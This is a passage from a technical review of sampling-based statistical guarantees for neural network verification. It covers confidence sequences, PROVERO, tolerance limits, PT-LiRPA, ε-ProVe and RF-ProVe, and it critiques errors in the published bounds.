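*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result that covers the usual fixed-n intervals, including Hoeffding's and Clopper–Pearson. If a tester samples indefinitely and recomputes such an interval after every sample at a high enough confidence level, there is a true rate p that the interval will exclude at some point with probability 1. This happens because the observed rate k/n keeps fluctuating around p, and its deviations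 eventually exceed any fixed multiple of the interval's shrinking width.

The mistake is common in software for statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities by simulating a system many times. Budde and colleagues surveyed these tools and found ten that choose the sample size to reach a precision the user requests. Only two of the ten used a method with a valid guarantee by default. Kueffner and colleagues found the same mistake in six published methods for systems with unknown transition probabilities, where it invalidates the proofs of correctness.

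One safe alternative is to sample in two stages. The tester uses part of δ to get a rough interval for p, then uses the rest for a second sample, whose size is fixed using the worst case in that interval. Another safe alternative is to plan several checks and divide δ among them.

### PROVERO: a planned series of tests

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) describes PROVERO, a program that decides whether the violation rate p is below a threshold θ without estimating p itself. The user supplies θ, a margin ε and a confidence 1−δ. If p is at most θ, PROVERO answers "Yes" with probability at least 1−δ. If p is above θ+ε, it answers "No" with at least that probability. Between the two, the guarantee allows either answer, so a "Yes" rules out only rates above θ+ε.

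The building block is a test that separates a low rate θ₁ from a high rate θ₂. It draws

n = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂−θ₁)² · ln(1/δ′)

inputs and checks whether k/n falls below or above a cut-off between the two rates. Multiplicative Chernoff bounds set the cut-off so that each kind of error has probability at most δ′. Rates that are far apart take few samples to separate, so PROVERO tries the cheap tests first:

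1. It tests 0 against θ, and answers "Yes" if the result is low.
2. It tests θ+ε against 1, and answers "No" if the result is high.
3. If neither test settles the matter, it halves both intervals, keeping the ends at θ and θ+ε fixed, and tries again.
4. When neither interval is wider than ε, it tests θ against θ+ε and returns that answer.

In the first three steps, PROVERO skips any interval no wider than ε. The number of halvings has a known maximum, so the program can divide δ equally among the tests. The chance that at least one test errs is then at most δ, and the program can stop as soon as a test succeeds.

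The method needs relatively few samples when p is far from the threshold. For θ = 10%, ε = 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence, it returns "No" after 4,246 samples for a network with p = 30%.

Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 38 image classifiers, of which 33 were small networks that read handwritten digits and five were large networks with 15 to 50 million hidden units. A violation was a slightly altered image that received the wrong label, and PROVERO drew the alterations uniformly up to a given size. It returned an answer in more than 95% of cases, within 10 minutes per image on the small networks and about 33 minutes on the large ones. ERAN, a verifier used for the harder task of proving that there are no violations at all, timed out on all five large networks. On the small ones, it was inconclusive for more than half the images once the alterations exceeded 0.05.

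They also looked for the largest alteration at which PROVERO still certified a violation rate below about 0.1%. Across images, the size of this alteration correlated strongly (0.86 on average) with the size of the smallest alteration that a standard attack needed to change the label. So on these networks, images with a low violation rate also tended to be harder to attack, although the mathematics does not guarantee this.

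The reported savings in samples depend on the baseline. On the small networks, with θ = 0.01% and ε = 0.1 percentage points, PROVERO used 80,424 samples on average, which Baluta and colleagues report as 687 times fewer than direct estimation. Their baseline for direct estimation is 12 ln(1/δ)/ε², or 55 million samples, but the ordinary additive bound, with a margin of ε/2, would need 10.6 million.

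Adaptive testing doesn't account for the rest of the saving either. With θ below ε, the program skips the tests that could produce an early "Yes", so a network with few violations goes through every "No" test before reaching the final one. By the formula above, the full sequence takes about 83,100 samples, and Baluta and colleagues report a median of 83,121. Running only the final test, with the whole of δ, would give the same guarantee with about 19,000. The early tests save samples on networks that clearly violate the property too often, but here they quadrupled the number needed for networks with few violations. At these settings, a "Yes" rules out only rates above 0.11%, eleven times the threshold.

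If ε shrinks with θ, so that the answer stays meaningful, the number of samples grows as 1/θ. With ε = θ and 99% confidence, the final test alone takes 64,000 samples for a threshold of 0.1% and 64 million for a threshold of one in a million. At the 0.003 seconds per sample that Baluta and colleagues report for the large networks, 64 million samples would take more than two days for a single image.

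### Bounds that hold at every sample size

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, answers the same yes/no question without a schedule. After each input, the tester divides the probability of the results so far if p = θ+ε by their probability if p = θ. The tester answers "No" once this ratio reaches 1/δ and "Yes" once it falls to δ. For θ = 0.01%, ε = 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence, Wald's approximation gives an average of about 6,000 samples when p = θ, less than a third of the number needed for the single fixed test.

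A tester who wants an interval as well as a verdict can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each sample size n. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary intervals, where the interval at any given n contains p with probability at least 1−δ. In a confidence sequence, the probability that every interval contains p is at least 1−δ, so the tester can watch the results and stop for any reason, including that they look good.

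The simplest construction divides δ among the sample sizes. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) applies Hoeffding's bound at every n, with shares of δ that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Recomputing less often wastes less of δ. Voráček updates the interval only when n is a power of 2 and gives the update at n = 2ᴷ a share of δ/(K(K+1)). These shares add up to δ, and the resulting width is

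of order √((ln(1/δ) + ln ln n)/n),

which is the best possible rate. The term ln ln n, the cost of unlimited looking, grows so slowly that it is below 3 for a hundred million samples. A careless division can ruin the method, however. Kueffner and colleagues show that if the tester checks at equal intervals and cuts the share by a constant factor each time, the width never shrinks to 0. The term ln(1/share) then grows in proportion to n and cancels the benefit of the extra data.

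A second construction uses betting. For each candidate rate p₀, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on every test result at odds that would be fair if the true rate were p₀. Before each test, the gambler estimates the rate as q = (k+½)/(n+1), where k is the number of violations in the n tests so far, and stakes a fraction q of the money on a violation and 1−q on no violation. The money is multiplied by q/p₀ after a violation and by (1−q)/(1−p₀) otherwise. If p₀ is the true rate, the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality for a whole sequence, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The tester discards each p₀ for which the wealth reaches 1/δ, and the remaining values form the interval.

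This is close to the Chernoff derivation. If the gambler always stakes q = p₀+ε, the wealth after n tests is eˢᵏ/(1−p₀+p₀eˢ)ⁿ, where s is the value that minimised the Chernoff bound. Ville's inequality bounds the probability that this wealth is ever large, across all sample sizes, while Markov's inequality bounds it at only one sample size.

Voráček tested both constructions on an image classifier. The task was to decide, at 99.9% confidence, whether the share of noisy copies of an image that receive the same label exceeds a threshold. Standard practice is to draw 100,000 copies. Depending on the threshold, the betting method needed 531 to 2,169 copies on average, and the power-of-2 method needed 635 to 2,670. Both methods stop once it is clear which side of the threshold the share is on, and this happens early for most images because their shares are far from the threshold.

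Because the betting interval allows sampling to stop at any time, it is wider than necessary when the sample size is fixed. For 10 violations in 1,000 tests, the 95% betting interval is about 0.24% to 2.6%, unless earlier looks at the data have already narrowed it, compared with 0.48% to 1.83% for Clopper–Pearson.

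## Bounding the rate when no violation is seen: tolerance limits

When none of the n tests shows a violation, the estimate k/n is 0, and the tester mainly needs an upper limit on p. A theorem that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942 gives one. It also applies to numerical outputs, so it can show how wide a safety margin most inputs have as well as whether they pass. Such a limit, called a tolerance limit, is computed from a sample so that, with a stated confidence, at least a fraction R of the population falls within it.

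### Wilks's theorem

Let g(x) be a number computed from the network's output on input x, such as a safety margin. For the collision-avoidance property φ2, where "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score, g could be the highest of the other four scores minus the score for "clear of conflict", which is positive when the property holds. If we draw n inputs independently from the sampling distribution, then with confidence at least 1−Rⁿ, at least a fraction R of all inputs have a margin no smaller than the smallest in the sample.

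To prove this, suppose that g varies continuously, and let q be the margin that a fraction 1−R of inputs fall below. If any sampled margin is at or below q, then so is the smallest one, and at least a fraction R of inputs have margins above it. So the limit can be wrong only if all n sampled margins are above q. Each is above q with probability R, and the samples are independent, so the probability of an error is Rⁿ. If many inputs share the same margin, this probability is at most Rⁿ.

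Nothing in this argument depends on how the outputs are distributed. To get confidence 1−δ, the tester needs Rⁿ ≤ δ, which means

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(R),

rounded up to a whole number. The table gives the sample sizes.

| Fraction R | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 95% | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 99.5% | 598 | 919 | 1,379 |
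| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

If the smallest of 1,379 randomly sampled margins is 0.2, then with 99.9% confidence at least 99.5% of inputs have a margin of 0.2 or more. Halving 1−R, the fraction of inputs the guarantee leaves out, roughly doubles the required sample size, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% multiplies it by only 2.3.

### Clean tests of a pass/fail property

For a property that an input either satisfies or violates, the theorem reduces to a fact about coin tosses. A network with violation rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1−p)ⁿ. The zero-failure bound is the value of p at which this probability equals δ:

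p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

Any network with a higher rate would produce a clean sample with probability below δ. Setting R = 1−p turns this into Wilks's formula. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) uses this pass/fail version to decide how many clean samples a candidate region needs before the program accepts it. The formula also shows that the earlier example needed only 299 clean tests, not 300, for a rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

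For large n the bound is close to ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence ln(1/δ) is 2.996, which gives the "rule of three": after n clean tests, p is at most about 3/n. The numerator is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%. The approximation is always higher than the exact bound, so it never understates the limit on p. For 10 clean tests it gives 30%, compared with an exact bound of 25.9%, and for 1,000 it gives 0.3%, compared with 0.299%.

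The rule of three applies when the tester planned from the start to report only an upper limit. If the tester would have reported a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval after seeing violations, half of δ is reserved for the lower end. For k = 0 the upper end is then 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n), or about 3.7/n at 95% confidence.

The Chernoff bound gives the same answer here. When a sample contains no violations, the relative entropy D(0‖p) is −ln(1−p), so e^(−n·D(0‖p)) is exactly (1−p)ⁿ. The additive form, which replaces the relative entropy with 2ε², is much looser. To show that p is below one in a million at 99% confidence, a tester needs about 4.6 million tests with no violations. An additive estimate with a one-sided margin of one in a million needs ln(1/δ)/(2ε²), or 2.3 trillion tests, because its sample size grows as 1/ε² rather than 1/ε. On the navigation networks described earlier, 4.6 million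 tests would take less than three seconds.

The zero-failure bound needs fewer samples than the additive guarantee, but it applies only if the sample contains no violations, while the additive guarantee holds whatever the count. To pass reliably, a network must have a violation rate far below the bound. In the 4.6-million-sample test, a network with a true rate of one in two million meets the requirement but passes only 10% of the time. For a 95% chance of passing, its rate would have to be about one in 90 million. A tester can stop at the first violation without weakening the guarantee, because the test has already failed. Continuing with a larger sample after a violation is the error described earlier under stopping rules, unless the plan allowed for it.

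### Limits on both sides

Some applications need a lower and an upper limit together, for example on a steering angle. The obvious choice is the range from the smallest to the largest sampled value, but this range covers a fraction R of inputs with a lower confidence than either end does alone:

1 − nRⁿ⁻¹ + (n−1)Rⁿ.

To see why, replace each sampled value by the fraction of all inputs that lie below it. If g varies continuously, these fractions are n independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, and they cut the unit interval into n+1 gaps. The gaps are interchangeable: shuffling them doesn't change their joint distribution. The two outer gaps, which the range misses, therefore have the same total length, in distribution, as the first two gaps. That length is the second-smallest of the n fractions. It exceeds 1−R only if at most one of the n draws falls below 1−R, and this happens with probability

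Rⁿ + n(1−R)Rⁿ⁻¹.

Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula above.

With 59 samples and R = 95%, the two-sided confidence is only about 80%. Reaching 95% takes 93 samples. For R = 99% at 95% confidence, a two-sided limit needs 473 samples, compared with 299 for a one-sided limit. The earlier stopping example also needed 473 tests to certify a rate below 1% with one violation allowed, because both calculations use the probability that at most one draw lands in a region of probability 1−R. Combining two one-sided limits is also valid, but if each end may miss 2.5% of inputs with an error probability of 2.5%, the tester needs 146 samples instead of 93.

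### The same formulas in other fields

Nuclear engineers often simulate a reactor accident 59 times, drawing uncertain quantities such as initial power and heat transfer at random, and take the highest fuel cladding temperature across the runs as an upper limit for 95% of cases at 95% confidence. They need 124 runs to set limits on three outputs at once. But if the three limits are fixed beforehand and the only question is whether a run stays within all of them, each run either passes or fails, and 59 runs with no violations are enough.

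Scenario optimisation, a method from control engineering, generalises the theorem to designs with several adjustable numbers. The engineer draws n random situations and finds the best design that works in all of them. Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved in 2008 that, for convex problems with d adjustable numbers, the probability that the design fails in more than a fraction 1−R of all situations is at most

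Σ C(n, i) (1−R)ⁱ Rⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d−1.

Finding the highest lower limit that no sample falls below is such a problem with d = 1, and the sum is then Rⁿ. Finding the narrowest range that contains all samples has d = 2, and the sum then gives the two-sided formula.

Conformal prediction also starts by ordering the samples, but it usually gives a different guarantee. The next input is equally likely to hold any rank among the n+1 draws, so it falls below all n earlier ones with probability 1/(n+1), which is 1.7% for n = 59. This figure is an average over all the sets of inputs the tester might have drawn, and an unlucky set can leave far more than 1.7% of inputs below its minimum. Wilks's theorem guarantees that at most 5% of sets of 59 leave more than 5% of inputs below their minimum.

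### Sampled ranges inside a verifier

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use tolerance limits to speed up a verifier. Their method, PT-LiRPA, builds on LiRPA, a family of verifiers that use straight-line approximations. For each hidden node, a LiRPA verifier computes an interval that contains every weighted sum the node can produce on the given box. If the interval lies on one side of 0, the ReLU is linear there and needs no approximation. If the interval straddles 0, the verifier encloses the ReLU between straight lines, which are further apart when the interval is wider. Working back from the output, the verifier combines these lines into two linear functions, one below the network's output and one above it, whose extremes on the box are easy to compute.

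The resulting output bounds are sound, meaning they are certain to hold, but they are often loose because the intervals are too wide and the excess accumulates from layer to layer. PT-LiRPA replaces each interval with the range of sums observed on random inputs. On a toy network with two inputs and four hidden nodes, the true output range is −33 to 18.9. Plain interval arithmetic gives −56 to 32, and a standard LiRPA method called CROWN gives −42 to 24.3. CROWN with ranges from 10,000 samples gives −34.4 to 24.2.

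The ranges can miss some inputs, so the result holds only for part of the box. To cover a fraction R of it with confidence 1−δ in a network with m nodes, Marzari and colleagues allow each node to miss a fraction (1−R)/m. They draw a separate sample for each node, of size

n ≥ ln(1 − (1−δ)^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1−R)/m).

By this formula, the toy network would need about 24,000 samples per node, instead of 10,000, for the stated 99.9% coverage and 99% confidence.

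Lemma 3.1, which is behind the formula, also has a mistake. It gives the range from the smallest to the largest value a confidence of 1−Rⁿ, which is correct only for one end at a time. With a sample of one, the smallest and largest values coincide, so the range is a single point and covers none of a continuous distribution, yet the lemma gives 50% confidence that it covers half. The version published in December 2025 still has the one-sided formula. The paper on preimage bounds, which has three of the same authors, states the theorem correctly, for a minimum or a maximum.

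The correction requires a manageable number of extra samples. The two-sided formula needs 58% more samples than the one-sided one at 95% confidence and 34% more at 99.9%. For R = 99.5% at 99.9% confidence, the number rises from 1,379 to 1,843. In a network with 1,024 nodes, 99% coverage at 99% confidence takes 1.46 million samples per node instead of 1.18 million, an increase of 24%. The mistake doesn't affect the main experiments, which rely on a different theorem.

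### How far the remaining inputs can lie beyond the limit

A tolerance limit bounds how many inputs fall beyond it, but not how far. Suppose two networks both have a margin of 1 on 99.9% of inputs, but on the rest one has a margin of −0.01 and the other −1,000. A sample with no violations gives a limit of 1 for both networks, and for R = 99.5% that limit is correct. The size of a violation doesn't matter for properties where all violations are equally bad, but it does matter in PT-LiRPA, where a node value far outside its sampled range can make the bound on the output badly wrong.

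Marzari and colleagues therefore prove two results about the gap between the smallest sampled value and the true minimum. Theorem 3.5 assumes a Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving the input by some distance changes the node's value by at most L times that distance. If any sampled input lies within Δ/L of the point where the minimum occurs, the smallest sampled value is at most Δ too high. The chance that all n samples miss this ball gives

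P(gap ≤ Δ) ≥ 1 − exp(−n · c · (Δ/L)ᵈ),

where d is the number of inputs and c is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. The formula takes the box to have volume 1 and the ball to lie entirely inside it. If the minimum is at a corner of the box, as it is for a linear function with no zero weights, only a 2ᵈ-th part of the ball lies inside, and the sample has to be 2ᵈ times as large.

Even without that factor, the theorem is of little use for networks with more than a few inputs. For Δ/L = 0.1 and 99% confidence, a network with five inputs needs about 87,000 samples. The navigation networks, with 22 inputs, would need about 6 × 10²⁴. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may become too loose in high dimensions, and turn to extreme-value theory, the statistics of sample minima and maxima.

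Theorem 3.7 estimates the gap from the spacing of the lowest sampled values. Sort the values as Y₁ ≤ Y₂ ≤ … ≤ Yₙ. The method lowers the smallest one by

(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1−δ′)⁻ᵃ − 1),

where δ′ is the permitted error probability for one end, and raises the largest one in the same way. The number a describes how quickly values thin out towards the minimum, and the method estimates it from the sample. The corrected range is meant to contain the node's value for every input in the box with probability at least 1−2δ′. With m nodes, the union bound gives 1−2mδ′ for all of them together. Unlike Wilks's theorem, this would be a guarantee for the whole box.

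The correction depends on much stronger assumptions. Near the minimum y₀, the fraction of inputs with values below y₀ + t must behave like a constant times tᵃ. *Estimation of the extreme value and the extreme points* gives sufficient conditions for the distribution of the suitably rescaled gap between Y₁ and y₀ to approach 1 − exp(−cyᵃ) as n grows. This result holds only in the limit, so it gives no error bound for a particular n. If no sample hits a narrow dip, the dip does not affect Y₁ and Y₂, and the correction estimates the wrong minimum.

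The theorem requires a smooth function, which a ReLU network is not, so Marzari and colleagues propose dividing the box into pieces on which each ReLU is always on or always off. They report discarding under 5% of samples on average in this step. But a network with many undecided nodes can produce far more pieces than there are samples, and the theorem requires many samples in any piece that might contain the minimum.

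The printed exponent also appears to be wrong. Given Y₂, the smallest value Y₁ behaves like a single random draw from the values below Y₂. Under the assumed law, U = ((Y₁−y₀)/(Y₂−y₀))ᵃ is then uniform between 0 and 1, so it is at most 1−δ′ with probability 1−δ′. Solving for the gap gives

Y₁ − y₀ ≤ (Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1−δ′)^(−1/a) − 1),

with −1/a where the paper has −a. The two agree only when a is 1. With the printed version, the true confidence is (1−δ′) raised to the power a². For δ′ = 1%, that is 96% if a is 2 and 78% if a is 5. A linear function on a box with d inputs normally has a = d, so the shortfall can be large.

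The toy network's results are consistent with this suspicion. After the correction, the upper ends for two of its four hidden nodes are 6.99 and 19.92, but the input (2, 3) produces 7 and 20. The correction was supposed to prevent such misses, though these are small and one sample is weak evidence.

### What PT-LiRPA achieved in tests

Marzari and colleagues measured how large a change to an image each method could certify as harmless, using ten images on each of seven networks and 350,000 samples per range. At a stated confidence of 99%, PT-LiRPA certified changes 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as CROWN did. Compared with PROVEN, an earlier probabilistic method, its certified changes ranged from barely larger to 3.3 times as large. Randomised smoothing, which certifies a classifier that averages over noisy copies of the image, did better than PT-LiRPA on one network and worse on the other six.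 PT-LiRPA's gain over newer verifiers of the LiRPA family was smaller, a factor of 1.4 to 1.9. Sampling the ranges took less than half a second in total per network.

They also added the sampled ranges to α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, and ran it on problems from the 2022 and 2023 verification competitions. The table shows how many cases each version reported as safe, unsafe or unknown.

| Problem set | α,β-CROWN | Time | With PT-LiRPA | Time |
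|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 26 s | 42 / 3 / 0 | 16 s |
| Two-input lattice networks | 15 / 17 / 0 | 90 s | 15 / 17 / 0 | 92 s |
| Photographs with altered lighting | 69 / 1 / 2 | 1,554 s | 71 / 1 / 0 | 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 15 / 3 / 6 | 1,430 s | 21 / 3 / 0 | 426 s |

The benefit comes mostly from the two image sets, where the original verifier ran out of time on eight cases and PT-LiRPA reported all eight as safe. No exact answer is available for those eight, so agreement on the easier cases is the only check.

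The stated 99% confidence is doubtful for these answers, even apart from the exponent. When the verifier cannot decide a box, it splits the box and draws new ranges for each part. Each new set of ranges can be wrong, but the stated confidence, 1−2mδ′, covers only one set. Keeping the guarantee over 100 parts would require a δ′ a hundred times smaller.

Smaller values of δ′ loosen the bounds, because the correction grows roughly as 1/δ′. On a digit-reading network with at least 1,024 hidden nodes, PT-LiRPA's bounds were tighter than those of α-CROWN, another verifier in the same family, when the confidence for each limit was at most 99.5%, and looser above that level. But to reach 99% confidence for the whole network, the union bound over 1,024 nodes requires 99.9995% for each limit, even before any splitting. This is hard to reconcile with the reported gains at 99%. The eight new "safe" answers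 are better read as the outcome of a thorough search that found no counterexample than as results with a known error probability.

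## Bounding violations region by region

A sample with no violations from the whole box limits how many inputs violate the property, but it doesn't show where the violations are. Engineers often need to know this, for example to retrain a network on the inputs it gets wrong, or to let it act unsupervised only in a certified part of the box, as with the shielded robot controllers described earlier. An obvious approach is to apply the zero-failure bound to many small boxes instead of one large one. This creates two statistical problems. The program runs thousands of tests, any of which can give a wrong result, and it uses random samples to decide where to place the boxes.

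### How ε-ProVe divides the box

ε-ProVe, the method in the paper on safe regions by Marzari and colleagues, divides the box in much the same way as the exact counter described earlier, but with n uniform samples in place of each call to the verifier. It accepts a box as safe if all n satisfy the property, marks it as unsafe if all n violate it, and otherwise cuts it in two and tests each part with n new samples. It stops cutting at a minimum size and leaves out any small boxes that are still mixed, so running out of cuts makes the accepted region smaller but not less safe. (The ε in the name is the side of the smallest box and has nothing to do with the error margin ε used so far.)

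The position of the cuts strongly affects speed. The preferred rule chooses the input and cutting point that best separate the passing samples from the failing ones. On the collision-avoidance network 2_1, this rule produced 2,462 accepted boxes in 27 seconds. Choosing the input at random and cutting at the median of the safe samples produced 22,853 boxes and took more than four minutes.

Marzari and colleagues used 3,500 samples per box, aiming for 99.9% overall confidence that at least R = 99.5% of the inputs in every accepted box were safe. They compared the accepted volume with the true safe share, which they counted exactly for the two-input networks and estimated from a million samples for the others.

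| Network | Accepted boxes | Accepted share | Safe share | Time for ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, no. 20 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
| Two inputs, no. 56 | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% | 0.3 s |
| Navigation 1 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 60.6 s |
| Navigation 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 s |
| ACAS Xu 2_1, φ2 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% | 26.9 s |
| ACAS Xu 3_3, φ2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 s |

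The accepted region is close to the full safe region in every row. As a bound on the violation rate, though, the result is poor. If the accepted boxes fill a share S of the original box, and at least a fraction R of each is safe, then

p ≤ 1 − R·S.

For network 2_1 this gives 3.0%, four times the sampled estimate of 0.75%. The sampled estimate used a million samples, took 0.6 seconds, and has a 99% interval of about 0.73% to 0.77%. So ε-ProVe is worth the extra computation only for someone who needs a map of the regions.

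In the two rows with a single box, the whole input region passed the first test and the program stopped. A verifier confirmed that neither network has any violations, which the 3,500 samples alone could not show.

### Making thousands of boxes hold at once

A single test goes wrong if the program accepts a box in which more than a fraction 1−R of the inputs are violations. By the zero-failure bound, this happens with probability at most Rⁿ. With m tests, the union bound limits the probability of any wrong acceptance to mRⁿ, and this is at most δ when

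n ≥ ln(m/δ) / ln(1/R).

Marzari and colleagues multiply the probabilities of success instead, requiring (1−Rⁿ)ᵐ ≥ 1−δ. The two conditions give almost the same n, which grows very slowly with the number of boxes:

| Number of tests m | Samples per box (R = 99.5%, 99.9% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,379 |
| 100 | 2,297 |
| 10,000 | 3,216 |
| 524,287 | 4,006 |

Ten times as many tests cost only about 460 more samples per box, because m appears inside a logarithm.

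The union bound also holds for tests that share samples. This would help PT-LiRPA, the verifier from the previous section. Marzari and colleagues draw a separate sample for every node in the network. A single sample about as large as one of these could serve all the nodes, since each node's value is a fixed function of the input. In a network with 1,024 nodes, that would cut the total amount of sampling by a factor of about 1,000.

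The theorem for ε-ProVe sets m to the number of boxes that the program returns, but m should be the number that it tests. Suppose the program tests 10,000 boxes, each with a violation rate just above 0.5%, and draws 1,838 samples per box, which is the right number for ten tests. Each box has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, so there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. If any pass, the program probably returns only one or two boxes, well under the ten that the sample size allows for, but every box it returns breaks the guarantee.

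Fixing this would take 14% more samples per box. The program cuts at most 18 times in a row, so it can test at most 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287 boxes, and the table shows that 4,006 samples per box, instead of the 3,500 used, would cover them all. The published results are probably sound on this point anyway, because with 3,500 samples the guarantee covers about 41,600 tests, and at the speed of the million-sample run, 27 seconds is enough for only about 13,000.

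ε-ProVe can use old samples to place its cuts without weakening the guarantee, because it draws new samples inside each box after fixing the box's edges. The chance of wrongly accepting a box is then at most Rⁿ, however the box was chosen.

Marzari and colleagues checked the guarantee on a two-input network by running an exact counter on all 252 accepted boxes. The counter found no violations in 250 of them and violation rates of 0.031% and 0.0488% in the other two. They compare these rates with a permitted rate of 0.05%, but for R = 99.5% the permitted rate is 0.5%. Rates this small are unsurprising, because a box with 0.05% violations passes 3,500 tests about 17% of the time.

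### The coverage theorem

The same theorem also gives a lower bound on how much of the safe region ε-ProVe finds. If this region can be divided into boxes whose sides are at least k times as long as those of the smallest box, the accepted boxes cover at least a fraction ((k−2)/k)ᵈ of it, where d is the number of inputs.

This part needs an extra condition. When every sample from a box violates the property, the program marks the whole box as unsafe, including any small safe pocket that the samples missed. Wilks's theorem limits such a pocket to a fraction 1−R of the box. To be confident of not throwing away a safe pocket as large as the smallest box, whose volume is v (εᵈ in the paper), the tester needs

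R > 1 − v.

With R = 99.5%, v would have to be more than 0.5% of the original box, which allows only seven halvings. The experiments allowed 18, which gives v = 2⁻¹⁸, or about 3.8 millionths. A single test at 99.9% confidence then needs 1.8 million samples, and 10,000 tests need 4.2 million samples per box. The coverage theorem therefore does not apply to experiments that used 3,500 samples per box.

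Even 1.8 million samples per box is too few for the researchers' cutting rule, because its cuts are uneven. One accepted box in their supplement has sides of about 0.00019 and 0.00042. Its volume is about 1/47 of 2⁻¹⁸, and setting v to this volume would require 86 million samples per box.

The guarantee would remain weak even with more samples. Halving a five-input box 18 times gives a cube with sides of about 0.082, so k can be at most 12, and the theorem guarantees coverage of no more than 40% of the safe region. With 22 inputs, 18 halvings are too few to cut every side once, so k cannot reach the theorem's minimum of 3. The assumption about the shape of the safe region is also doubtful, because a ReLU network usually has slanted boundaries between safe and unsafe inputs, and no finite set of boxes exactly fills a region with a slanted edge.

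Comparing the accepted share with the sampled safe share gives much better evidence of coverage. Across all the networks tested, the accepted share fell short by 1.27% on average. Poor coverage also does less harm than a wrong acceptance, because it leaves usable inputs uncertified but doesn't certify bad ones.

### RF-ProVe: fewer and larger boxes

A list of thousands of tiny boxes is hard to inspect and can exhaust a computer's memory. RF-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues introduced in the paper on preimage bounds, uses decision trees to search for a shorter list. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as "is the third input below 0.4?", and each possible series of answers, called a leaf, corresponds to a box. Because the trees are built separately, boxes from different trees can overlap.

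The program labels 20,000 uniform samples as satisfying or violating the property and trains many shallow decision trees on random selections of them. Each leaf that contains no violating training samples becomes a candidate box. The program tests each candidate with n new samples, where n comes from Wilks's formula, and accepts it only if all of them satisfy the property. It stops once the accepted boxes cover a chosen share of the target region.

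Tests of the method used controllers for standard simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and steering an aircraft into formation (DubinsRejoin). In each case the target region was the set of states in which the network prefers a given action. Another version of the method drew no new samples and accepted every leaf that looked clean in training. The "error" in the table is the share of the returned region that lies outside the target region.

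| Task | ε-ProVe: boxes | RF-ProVe without new samples: boxes, error | RF-ProVe: boxes, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 72 | 19, 0.39% | 22, 0.3% |
| LunarLander | 440 | 190, 3.54% | 42, 0.3% |
| DubinsRejoin | 4,929 | 308, 3.43% | 136, 0.3% |

On DubinsRejoin, RF-ProVe reached 90% coverage in 66 seconds. ε-ProVe ran into memory problems at 85%. PREMAP (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose bounds are sound, covered 79% with 1,002 boxes in about 11 minutes.

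The new samples cut the error by a factor of about 12 on the two harder tasks and made little difference on CartPole. A leaf can appear free of violations because few training samples fell into it.

### Why a box needs new samples

The full version of RF-ProVe keeps a shortcut that undermines its guarantee. If a clean leaf already contains at least n training samples, the program accepts it without drawing new ones. Wilks's theorem does not cover this case, because the training procedure placed the leaf's edges to exclude violating samples, which is partly why the samples inside are clean.

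The effect can be large even for a network with one input. Suppose its violations lie in many thin slivers spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, with a total violation rate just above 0.5%. Any wide subinterval then has nearly the same rate and should fail the test for R = 99.5%. If the subinterval is fixed beforehand, the chance that 1,379 samples from it contain no violations is only 0.1%. But 20,000 training samples contain about 100 violations, and a tree can place its cuts around the longest run of samples without one. That run has about a 9% chance of containing at least 1,379 samples, so the error probability is about 90 times the stated 0.1%. With more inputs, there are many more boxes to choose from.

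The shortcut of reusing samples affects only large boxes, because a leaf with 1,379 of 20,000 uniform samples fills around 7% of the input region. Avoiding it would require 1,379 new samples per box, which take about a millisecond on networks of this kind. Li and colleagues also shape their boxes with a tree fitted to samples, but they certify each box with sound bounds from CROWN, so reusing samples cannot invalidate the result.

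RF-ProVe also lacks the correction for many tests. Its formula for n contains no m, and the total sample counts Marzari and colleagues report for 1,024 boxes match 1,379 samples per box. The 99.9% confidence therefore holds for each candidate box separately. They consider forests with up to 32,000 candidate boxes, and a joint guarantee covering all 32,000 would take 3,448 samples per box.

Overlapping boxes cause another problem. If the boxes are disjoint and at most 0.5% of each is bad, then at most 0.5% of the combined region is bad. But suppose ten boxes share nearly all their good inputs and have their bad inputs in different places. The combined region is hardly larger than one box, yet it contains the bad inputs of all ten, so nearly 5% of it can be bad. The proof of RF-ProVe's theorem adds up the volumes of the boxes as if they did not overlap.

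A tester who only needs a guarantee for the combined region can avoid all three problems by freezing the list of boxes and drawing a final set of samples from their union. If 0.3% of a million new samples are bad, the exact upper limit is about 0.32% at 99.9% confidence. This is one test of a fixed region, so it needs no correction for the number of boxes. However, it gives no guarantee for any particular box, and a small box in the union could be bad throughout.

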